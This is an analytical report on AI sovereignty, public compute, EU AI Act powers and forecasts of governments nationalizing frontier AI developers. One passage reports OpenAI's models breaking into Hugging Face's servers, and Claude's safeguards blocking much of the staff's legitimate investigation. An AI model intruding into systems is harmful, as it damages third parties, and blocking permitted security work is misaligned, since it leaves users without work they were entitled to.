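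Matching the ability of an older model gets cheaper quickly, because better methods halve the computing power required about every eight months. At the same cluster prices, the 4,000 chips that trained Large 4 would cost roughly $120 million to $200 million, which many governments could afford. Those governments would also need researchers and money for failed experiments, and would end up with a model well behind the American ones.

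The argument's weakest step is the assumption that a shutdown like the one in June will happen again. That shutdown was short, and no second such order is known. American developers also earn a growing share of their revenue abroad and don't want to lose it. Woodward and Rogoyski reply that governments tend to reuse a tool once they have shown that it works. Lutnick's letter withdrawing the order supports them, because he kept the right to reimpose it.

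### Four ways to reduce the dependence

Suppose Portugal's health service uses an American model to look for flaws in hospital software, and the US government cuts off foreign access. Woodward and Rogoyski's remedies would leave the service in different positions a few days later.

A health service's contract with a foreign developer could promise 90 days' notice before access ends, but the developer could not lawfully keep that promise if its government ordered an immediate cutoff. An agreement between governments is a better guarantee because it binds the government that issues such orders. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and remedies if access fails. Such an agreement costs little money but may require political concessions. The United Arab Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation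 with China in return for chips and a planned five-gigawatt AI campus.

The main weakness is that Washington would probably insist on an exception for national security, its reason for the June order. Despite decades of alliance, Europe had little trust in such assurances about satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis, so Europe paid for its own system, Galileo. Small countries also have less to bargain with than the Netherlands, which has ASML, and are often absent from the talks. Chesterman cites a 2024 United Nations estimate that a hundred states had joined none of the seven most important international AI initiatives.

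**Domestic computers.** Portugal could run a model in its own data centre, where no foreign company could switch it off. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that serving a government and its critical services would cost tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for running Kimi K3, which would cost about $2 million to $3 million at the cluster prices above.

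But the health service can run a model itself only if it has the weights, and Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish theirs. The companies could install a private copy, as Anthropic did for the Pentagon, but sending weights to Lisbon would be much more clearly an export than answering questions from California, and the US government could forbid it. The chips are also mostly American. About 70 percent of the national AI projects counted by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, have a foreign partner, usually an American one. Depending on foreign chips is still safer than depending on foreign models, because a ban on chip exports would delay Portugal's next data centre but would not shut down its existing one.

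Open-weight models usually cost nothing to download, and Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that adapting one to a national language costs less than $10 million. If the health service already had a copy of Mistral's Large 4 and enough chips, it could return to work on Monday with that weaker model. It might not be able to hire a Portuguese cloud company to run the model, because, as Maier notes, Mistral's licence requires a separate agreement from anyone who sells it as a service.

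It is hard to say how much weaker an open-weight substitute would be. Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, but that estimate predates the autumn releases. When Artificial Analysis introduced harder tests in October, the gap on its index grew from 3 points to 12. The 12-point gap counts Kimi K3.1 Pro as an open-weight model, although nobody could download its weights yet. The gap was 26 points for the best model whose weights had been published.

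A weaker model is sometimes more useful. In July, OpenAI's models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Hugging Face's staff tried to investigate with Claude. According to Nolan, Claude's safeguards blocked much of the work, so the staff switched to an open model from Z.ai.

Stock, who was selling a competing model, told Nolan that nobody can cut off access to published weights. He questioned whether businesses should trust Chinese models, which might face export controls or secretly leak data. But customers who have already downloaded Chinese weights cannot be cut off from them either. Export controls are a fair concern for future versions, since Beijing's licensing system could delay or stop them.

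The US government could restrict open models too. In July, an association representing 179 founders and companies protested in response to reports that the government might limit Chinese open models. Companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and Mistral then responded with a joint statement supporting open weights. Because of the risk of restrictions, Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to store open models' weights themselves and practise switching to those models.

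Portugal could pool its money with its neighbours to build larger computers than it could afford alone. The partners would have to agree on where to build them and who uses them first, and a shared computer would help immediately only if it already ran a suitable model. The EU's planned "gigafactories" are the largest project of this kind. Five of them with 100,000 processors each would together have 500,000, fewer than the 550,000 that Woodward and Rogoyski attribute to one SpaceX site. European industry also pays about twice the American price for electricity.

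### Public computers and models

Governments have made more progress with computers than with models. Britain, for example, increased its public AI computing capacity about tenfold within a year of its January 2025 plan, largely with the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol. But Isambard-AI draws only about 5 megawatts, and the £2 billion that Britain has committed to public computing until 2030 would not pay for one frontier cluster at the prices above.

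| Project | Budget | Result or plan |
|---|---|---|
| EU gigafactories | Part of a plan to mobilise €200 billion in public and private money | Four or five sites planned |
| JUPITER supercomputer, Germany | About €500 million from the EU and Germany | In use since 2025, with about 24,000 Nvidia chips |
| British public computing | £2 billion | From 2 to 21 exaFLOPS (billions of billions of operations per second) |
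| British national supercomputer | £750 million | Planned for 2030 |
| British Sovereign AI Unit | £500 million | Investing in domestic companies since April 2026 |
| Swiss AI Initiative | At least 20 million francs, plus computing time | Apertus models published in September 2025 |

Apertus is the closest example so far of the publicly built model that Bruce Schneier called for. Two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre built it and published its weights, training data and methods. The European Open Source AI Index prefers this approach to that of Mistral, which keeps its training data private, and argues that Mistral draws attention away from more open projects. Researchers can examine Apertus much more thoroughly than Large 4. But the largest version of Apertus has 70 billion parameters, and training it took about a third of the computing power estimated above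 for Large 4, so it is not a substitute for Claude.

Britain's national model is also meant to have open weights. A consortium of British companies is training it on Isambard-AI and planned to release it in late 2026. OpenEuroLLM, a three-year EU project that began in February 2025, has €37.4 million for models in European languages. Budgets of this size can pay for useful translation or public-service tools, but a single frontier training programme costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

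### What the AI Act lets the EU do

The EU has more power as a regulator than as a developer. Its AI Act has imposed duties on developers of new general-purpose models since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since August 2, 2026. The law applies to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever the company is based.

The Act's strictest duties apply to developers of models with "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations has such risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold or of learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Large 4 is over the threshold by the estimate above, so Mistral has the same duties as Anthropic.

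| Power | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|
| Information | Demand documents about the model and its testing |
| Evaluation | Examine the model itself or through outside experts, with access to the source code if necessary |
| Correction | Tell the developer to comply, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU |
| Fines | Up to 3 percent of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

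For a developer with yearly revenue of €50 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.5 billion. The EU therefore has stronger legal powers to inspect Claude than CAISI does, since CAISI relies on voluntary agreements.

These powers fall short of state control of the developers. A company can release a model without the Commission's approval, and the Commission can withdraw one only if there is a breach of the Act or a serious risk. The developer can challenge that decision in the EU's courts. This is closer to how governments regulate food or cars than to China's filing system or Lutnick's June order.

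The Act also gives the EU no power to make a foreign company supply a model. The Commission can remove Fable 5 from the European market, but it could not have restored it in June. A developer can avoid the Act by staying out of Europe, as Meta did in 2024 when, citing unpredictable European regulation, it withheld versions of Llama that could process images. The Act does not cover military or national security uses, so it would not settle a dispute like the Pentagon's with Anthropic.

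The Commission also has a conflict of interest over Mistral, because it enforces the Act against the company and set up a fund that gains if Mistral's value rises. The Commission might appear to be protecting a European competitor if it decides strictly against Anthropic, or protecting the fund's investment if it is lenient towards Mistral.

If the Commission made a developer withdraw an American model, it would hurt many of the same European users as the June shutdown did. The Commission could threaten this more credibly if those users had a good alternative, so its influence over foreign developers depends partly on whether Mistral or another supplier can catch up.

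## Predictions that governments will take over AI companies

The June shutdown showed allied governments that Washington could cut off their access to a model without owning any part of the company that made it. Forecasters disagree about whether the US government will continue to rely on control without ownership. Some expect it to run its own project to build the most advanced AI, while others expect it to gradually increase its control over private companies. By early December 2026, neither the United States nor China had nationalized a frontier developer.

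### Aschenbrenner's government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known prediction in 2024. Situational Awareness' *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his long essay on the future of AI, expects "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do almost any intellectual work as well as people can. The argument has four main premises:

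1. AI will soon do AI research itself, and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, will follow within a few years.
2. Superintelligence will bring "a decisive economic and military advantage", as Aschenbrenner (2024) puts it.
3. China can still win the race, and private companies cannot protect their secrets from a foreign state.
4. Both governments will recognise this within a few years and devote huge resources to winning, according to *Summary of Situational Awareness*.

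Aschenbrenner concludes that no start-up can be left to handle superintelligence, and that its final development will take place in a secure government facility.

A government takeover does not follow even if all four premises are true. A government that fears theft can make private companies improve their security, and private contractors already build American fighter jets and submarines. The third premise also had a deadline, which has passed. Aschenbrenner wrote in June 2024 that American developers would leak key breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months, according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). Chinese companies have evidently trained models on American models' answers, but this is different from stealing research secrets, and a successful theft might never become public.

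The main prediction has until the end of 2028 to come true, and "some form of" project could mean many things. Kokotajlo and colleagues made a more specific prediction in 2025, according to *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* (2025), a report on a forecasting workshop. They expected the government to partner closely with the leading American developer by 2027 and control key decisions about training and release. In 2026 officials delayed one release and suspended two other models, but they did not decide when a company could start or stop training in either case.

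### Control through many small measures

Cheng and Katzke, two AI governance researchers, argued in 2024 that a single government project was unlikely. They agreed that AI would become a national security concern and that the US government would want more control over it. But they argued that buying or seizing an industry with more than $1 trillion in private funding would be legally and politically difficult, and would remove the competition that had put American companies ahead. They instead predicted "soft nationalization", in which the government could get most of what it wanted through less drastic measures and would take companies over only as a last resort.

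They listed 13 groups of measures, each ranging from mild to severe. Oversight, for example, ranges from monitoring a company to stationing officials permanently inside it. Control of customers ranges from requiring a company to disclose them to making a government agency the only distributor. The government would combine measures to suit each threat.

The US government used several of these measures in 2026. It commented on OpenAI's list of early customers, required a licence for foreign use of Anthropic's models and excluded Anthropic from military work. It did not appoint directors, approve executives, restrict where researchers could work or require permission for training runs.

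The soft nationalization theory has been right so far about ownership, but it is hard to refute. If every inspection or government contract counts as soft nationalization, banks and drug companies are softly nationalized too. Control has also not grown steadily. In January 2025 Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's order requiring companies to report very large training runs, and the chip rule of November 2026 abolished the export category for model weights. Anyone who argues that control grows steadily has to explain why these reversals happened while models were becoming more capable.

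A full takeover is easier to define, and no American developer is close to one. The question *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized* on Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events, counts a company as nationalized if the government has majority ownership with voting rights or comprehensive control. Control is comprehensive if, for example, most of the following are true: all the company's staff are federal employees, and the government approves its executives, owns its research, and is the only legal distributor of its products.

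### Three stages before seizure

The June 2026 essay in The Cairo Review arranges similar measures in three stages and predicts that Washington will consider seizure only if those measures fail or a crisis occurs.

| Stage | Typical measures | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Mandatory reports, model tests, disclosure of large computing clusters | Mostly voluntary, through CAISI, the June order and the accord |
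| Conditional permission | Limits on releases, approved users, restrictions on publishing weights | Used case by case, with Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 |
| Operational integration | Classified development, priority for chips and power, secure facilities | Partial, through classified use and engineers at the NSA |

The stages have not come in this order, so the list works better as a description of kinds of control than as a timetable. Claude was supporting classified work well before the US government restricted any release, and the government withheld permission for Fable 5 without first creating a general duty to report.

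The essay has been more accurate about how state control grows. It predicts that control will grow little through legislation and mainly through improvised responses to crises, after which officials ask for clearer powers. The Fable 5 dispute led to bills and a secret testing framework, but by December Congress had not passed a licensing law. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn, an early sign of more drastic thinking, mentioned "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence.

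The Cairo Review also holds AI executives partly responsible, because comparing their products to nuclear weapons gives the state a reason to treat those products as weapons. Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects the comparison because the same chips run video games and medical scanners. Huang has an obvious interest in selling chips freely, but that doesn't affect the argument. A company that says its model is too dangerous for the public has accepted that someone must decide who gets it, and voters may prefer that officials decide.

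For China, the essay predicts "steering before seizure". Even in a crisis, Beijing would probably begin by tightening licensing, requiring access to models, controlling computing power and limiting use abroad. The export catalogue that the Commerce Ministry proposed in October fits this prediction.

### Which triggers have occurred

Each prediction depends on events that would push the US government to act. Cheng and Katzke presented theirs as illustrations and did not claim that any was likely.

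| Trigger in the United States | Who names it | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The race with China intensifies as superintelligence approaches | Aschenbrenner | Partly: the race has intensified, but there is no government project |
| China obtains key research secrets | Aschenbrenner | Not publicly known |
| Hundreds of top researchers leave for rival countries | Cheng and Katzke | Not publicly known |
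| China makes a breakthrough in autonomous weapons | Cheng and Katzke | Not publicly known |
| A company's AI makes very deadly viruses easy to design | Cheng and Katzke | Not publicly known |
| A model crosses a widely recognized danger threshold | The Cairo Review | Yes, for hacking, with Mythos |
| Officials learn too late about a new ability or release | The Cairo Review | Partly: they knew when Fable 5 would launch, but Amazon told them about the bypass |
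| The armed forces come to depend on frontier models | The Cairo Review | Partly: the NSA uses Mythos, but the Pentagon could afford to drop Anthropic |
| A geopolitical shock, such as a Chinese breakthrough or a large gap in chip controls | The Cairo Review | Partly: Chinese companies rented chips abroad until the November rule limited this |

The US government's response to each of these events stopped well short of a takeover. After Mythos, it controlled who could use the model. When Chinese companies rented advanced chips in Malaysia, it regulated the data centres and left American developers alone. These responses support the gradual theories, but only for moderate pressures. Cheng and Katzke accept that a catastrophe could lead to seizure, and so does the Cairo Review essay. Both differ from Aschenbrenner mainly on whether the government would act before a catastrophe.

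Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, instead recommend, rather than predict, a takeover with a financial trigger. The markets accepted Anthropic when it listed in November, and OpenAI has not yet listed.

The Cairo Review essay names five conditions under which Beijing might consider harder measures.

| Trigger in China | By December 2026 |
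|---|---|
| An indispensable company resists state guidance | Not publicly known |
| A model causes a major safety or political incident | Not publicly known |
| War, a crisis over Taiwan, or sanctions that threaten computing power | Partly: the United States has limited rented chips |
| American companies cross a dangerous threshold while China relies on private firms with different priorities | Partly: Mythos alarmed officials, but no Chinese frontier company is known to have defied them |
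| Companies escape control through foreign data centres or foreign capital | Partly: some used both, and the two governments have since restricted them |

The American chip rule affects two of these conditions in opposite ways. It threatens China's supply of computing power, which gives Beijing a reason to take direct control of what remains. But it also gives officials more influence over companies that have to return to Chinese data centres, so they have less need to seize those companies.

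### What a seized company would lose

A government can seize chips and model weights, but much of a frontier AI company's value comes from its researchers' knowledge of which experiments failed and how to interpret a training run that goes wrong. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* (2026), by jhallard, a former engineer at such a company, describes how coercion could destroy this value.

In this scenario, the government forces a developer to remove a model's restrictions. The staff comply, but they stop working late and start documenting everything to protect themselves, so the work takes twice as long. Three or four senior researchers resign within a month, and their teams have to reorganise. Investors worry about more interference, and the company struggles to pay for computing power it has already ordered. The government guarantees its debts in return for board seats and more classified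 work. Security clearances then divide the staff, and customers leave for better models. By the time the government controls the company, it is no longer at the frontier.

If a government seizes a company that is seven months ahead of its nearest competitor, and the company then advances at half its former speed, it loses half a month of its lead every month and has none left after 14 months. A government that seized the company for its lead would then have lost what it wanted.

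The events of 2026 support only part of this argument. After the Pentagon dispute and the June shutdown, Anthropic still had a successful listing and one of the two highest-scoring models, so political pressure alone did not start the spiral. However, officials never made Anthropic retrain Claude or accept government directors, so the later steps remain untested. The essay also cites Meta, which spent enormous sums hiring top researchers and still lagged behind its competitors. Meta has since beaten Google on at least one test, so spending can apparently rebuild a team, although a government would have trouble matching Meta's salaries.

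A more serious reply is that a state can direct a company without seizing it. *Whether governments will control AGI is important* argues that existing laws are enough for a government to take control of AGI, and that informal monitoring and steering are fairly easy and can expand as AGI approaches. Lutnick needed no researchers to enforce the June export order, because Anthropic's own staff switched the models off. Researchers' unwritten knowledge protects a company from orders to invent something, but much less from orders to withhold a finished product, which are the kind Washington has issued.

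jhallard acknowledges that even the difficulty of ordering researchers to invent may protect companies only temporarily. Every frontier company is trying to automate its research. A company that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers is fragile, but one in which 15 executives supervise automated research looks more like an ordinary defence contractor, and officials know how to put pressure on executives. The government might therefore get more by waiting than by acting now, though nobody knows how far automation will go.

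Staff have less power to resist a takeover in China, where officials can stop researchers from travelling abroad. But researchers can still resign, join a domestic competitor or do the minimum, so a government that seized a company there would also risk losing staff and their effort.

### One project for the West

Some researchers think the American government should bring AI companies together in one project. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a partnership between the US government, democratic allies and companies such as Nvidia, Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic. It would be modelled on the F-35 fighter programme, in which a private company leads the work and allies get access according to what they contribute. The partners would jointly fund a large computing cluster in the United States and train one frontier model as a pilot. If the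 pilot succeeded, they could absorb the remaining private and national projects and give the partnership first claim on the best chips.

Belfield ranks this plan against a private project and a purely national one, with 1 as the best.

| Quality | Private | National | Allied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Free of harmful racing | 2 | 3 | 1 |
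| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

These are Belfield's judgements rather than measurements. Several are based on the idea that the people running a project with many partners have to explain their decisions to those partners. A president would find it harder to use advanced AI secretly against a rival, or against American democracy, if allies and companies expected to hear about important decisions. Rivals would then have less reason to fear a surprise attack.

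Under the plan, the allies would still depend on Washington. Belfield expects the US government to make the main decisions after notifying or consulting the others. Portugal could complain about another shutdown or leave the project, but it could not prevent the shutdown. Countries with something the project needed, such as the Netherlands with its chipmaking machines, would have more influence.

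The cost argument has also weakened since 2024. Belfield expected the largest clusters to cost hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, which few companies could risk. Anthropic has since raised more than $100 billion in a single listing. But the case against outright nationalization has become stronger, because buying the companies at market prices would now cost trillions.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers what would change if one project replaced several, whoever ran it.

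- *Racing.* Western companies could no longer neglect safety in order to beat one another. They would also stop checking each other's work and competing to look responsible. Combining their chips might extend the American lead over China and leave more time for caution, but China could respond by combining its own.
- *Security.* A single project would have fewer systems to protect and more money to protect them. It would also be a more attractive target, and if it grew very large it could have more people and buildings to guard than the separate companies did.
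- *Power.* No competitor would have the expertise to expose wrongdoing, and the project would have less reason to sell its best models widely. It would also be closer to the president, which increases the danger that a small group could use it to seize power.

Forethought concludes that a single project is probably harmful on balance, mainly because of the third effect, but that this is very uncertain. Legal safeguards could limit the project's power, but a government can repeal them. Competition is harder to abolish because companies have to compete to survive. The case for a single project becomes much stronger if governments can't secure and regulate several companies well enough.

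Supporters of a single project can also argue that every additional developer adds another chance of disaster. If five projects each have an independent 5 percent chance of building a catastrophically dangerous system, the chance that at least one does so is about 23 percent. But the risks are not independent, because the companies use similar methods and learn from each other's mistakes. A single project would also train many models, so its risk would not stay at 5 percent.

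Rising costs do not make a single project inevitable either. If training the best AI costs $100 billion and the market is worth $250 billion, two companies can split the market and both make a profit. Governments can also help competitors keep up by requiring the leading company to sell access to models nearly as good as its best, or to sell the weights of weaker models.

If the US government did centralize development, the project's design would matter a great deal. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) identifies four priorities and seven safety features. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* points out that the project's governing board would by default decide whose instructions the AI ultimately follows. The first successful project might therefore become a world government in practice, which is a reason to make it multilateral, democratic and temporary.

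Rival states might act against a national AI project before seeing how it was governed. Patell and Guest (2026) warn in *Demonstrating Restraint* that a country that feared for its survival could attack to stop the United States from gaining an overwhelming advantage. Private ownership gives rivals only limited reassurance, since Chinese military researchers have treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. An openly national project would remove even that reassurance.

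### Forecasts and betting odds

The most careful forecast comes from a 2025 workshop organised by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy considered an AI system, called AIR-10, that makes research on AI methods ten times faster. Assuming that this system "is first developed in the US by December 31st, 2035", they estimated the probability that it "is built and acquired via a USG-led project" (USG is the US government). A project counts only if the government decides when training starts and stops and acquires the finished model.

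The average answer was 34 percent, with an average uncertainty range of 11 to 61 percent. The experts gave 40 percent and the forecasters 28 percent. They divided the total as follows:

| Type of government-led project | Probability |
|---|---|
| Consortium of several laboratories | 14% |
| One private contractor | 9% |
| Government laboratory from the start | 4% |
| Nationalization during the project | 4% |
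| Legal compulsion of a private company | 3% |

The 4 percent for nationalization covers only a project that begins in a private company and moves to a government laboratory before completion. If the government nationalized a company before the project began, the project would count under government laboratories. A takeover after the system was finished would not count at all. Several participants thought officials were most likely to acquire the system after seeing what it could do.

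These probabilities are hard to estimate from history. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* compared 35 American innovations and found that the government had led 78 percent of very expensive projects but only 23 percent of past AI developments. An estimate based on these cases therefore depends heavily on whether frontier AI is regarded as a megaproject or as software. *Will the US Government Control the First AGI?* found that the government controlled 35 percent of innovations during wars and the Cold War and 19 percent in peacetime. Its illustrative figure for AGI was 30 to 31 percent, close to the workshop's.

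Online forecasts ask about different events, so their odds are not directly comparable.

| Date | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | "Transformative AI" comes from a "government project" (Metaculus) | 13% |
| September 2024 | The US government takes control of Anthropic "or its major technologies before 2030" (Manifold) | 22% |
| April 2026 | The same question | 23% |
| April 2026 | It will "functionally seize control of Anthropic by EOY2027", the end of 2027 (Manifold) | 14% |
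| August 2025 | The United States nationalizes SpaceX by January 2027 | About 11% |
| July 2026 | The same event | About 4% |
| June 2026 | The United States takes a stake in OpenAI before 2027 | 64% |

The workshop report cites the Metaculus figure. The longer-running Anthropic question, Manifold's *Will the US government take control of Anthropic or its major technologies*, barely moved between September 2024 and April 2026, even though the Pentagon dispute happened during that period. Bettors may have seen the dispute as an argument over a contract, but only 23 people had traded on the question by April. Manifold's *Will the US government functionally seize control of Anthropic by EOY2027?* had four traders. Both markets use play money, and their prices are little more than the opinions of a few interested people.

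The SpaceX odds come from an article on the trading site Webull, which warns that trading was thin in 2025. The OpenAI figure is much higher because a government shareholding of any size would count, even a small stake without special rights that left OpenAI's managers in charge. Prediction Hunt's *OpenAI Government Stake Hits 64% After Trump-Sanders-Altman Convergence* reports that the figure had jumped by 46 points as politicians and Altman endorsed versions of the idea.

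The answer to the shorter Anthropic question also depends heavily on wording. Its definition of functional control includes the "power to override the board of directors and executive leadership" on core decisions, including the deployment of models. For 18 days in June, the Commerce Department overrode Anthropic's decision to deploy two models. The published wording sets no minimum duration, though a strict reader would say that one temporary order is not functional control of a company.
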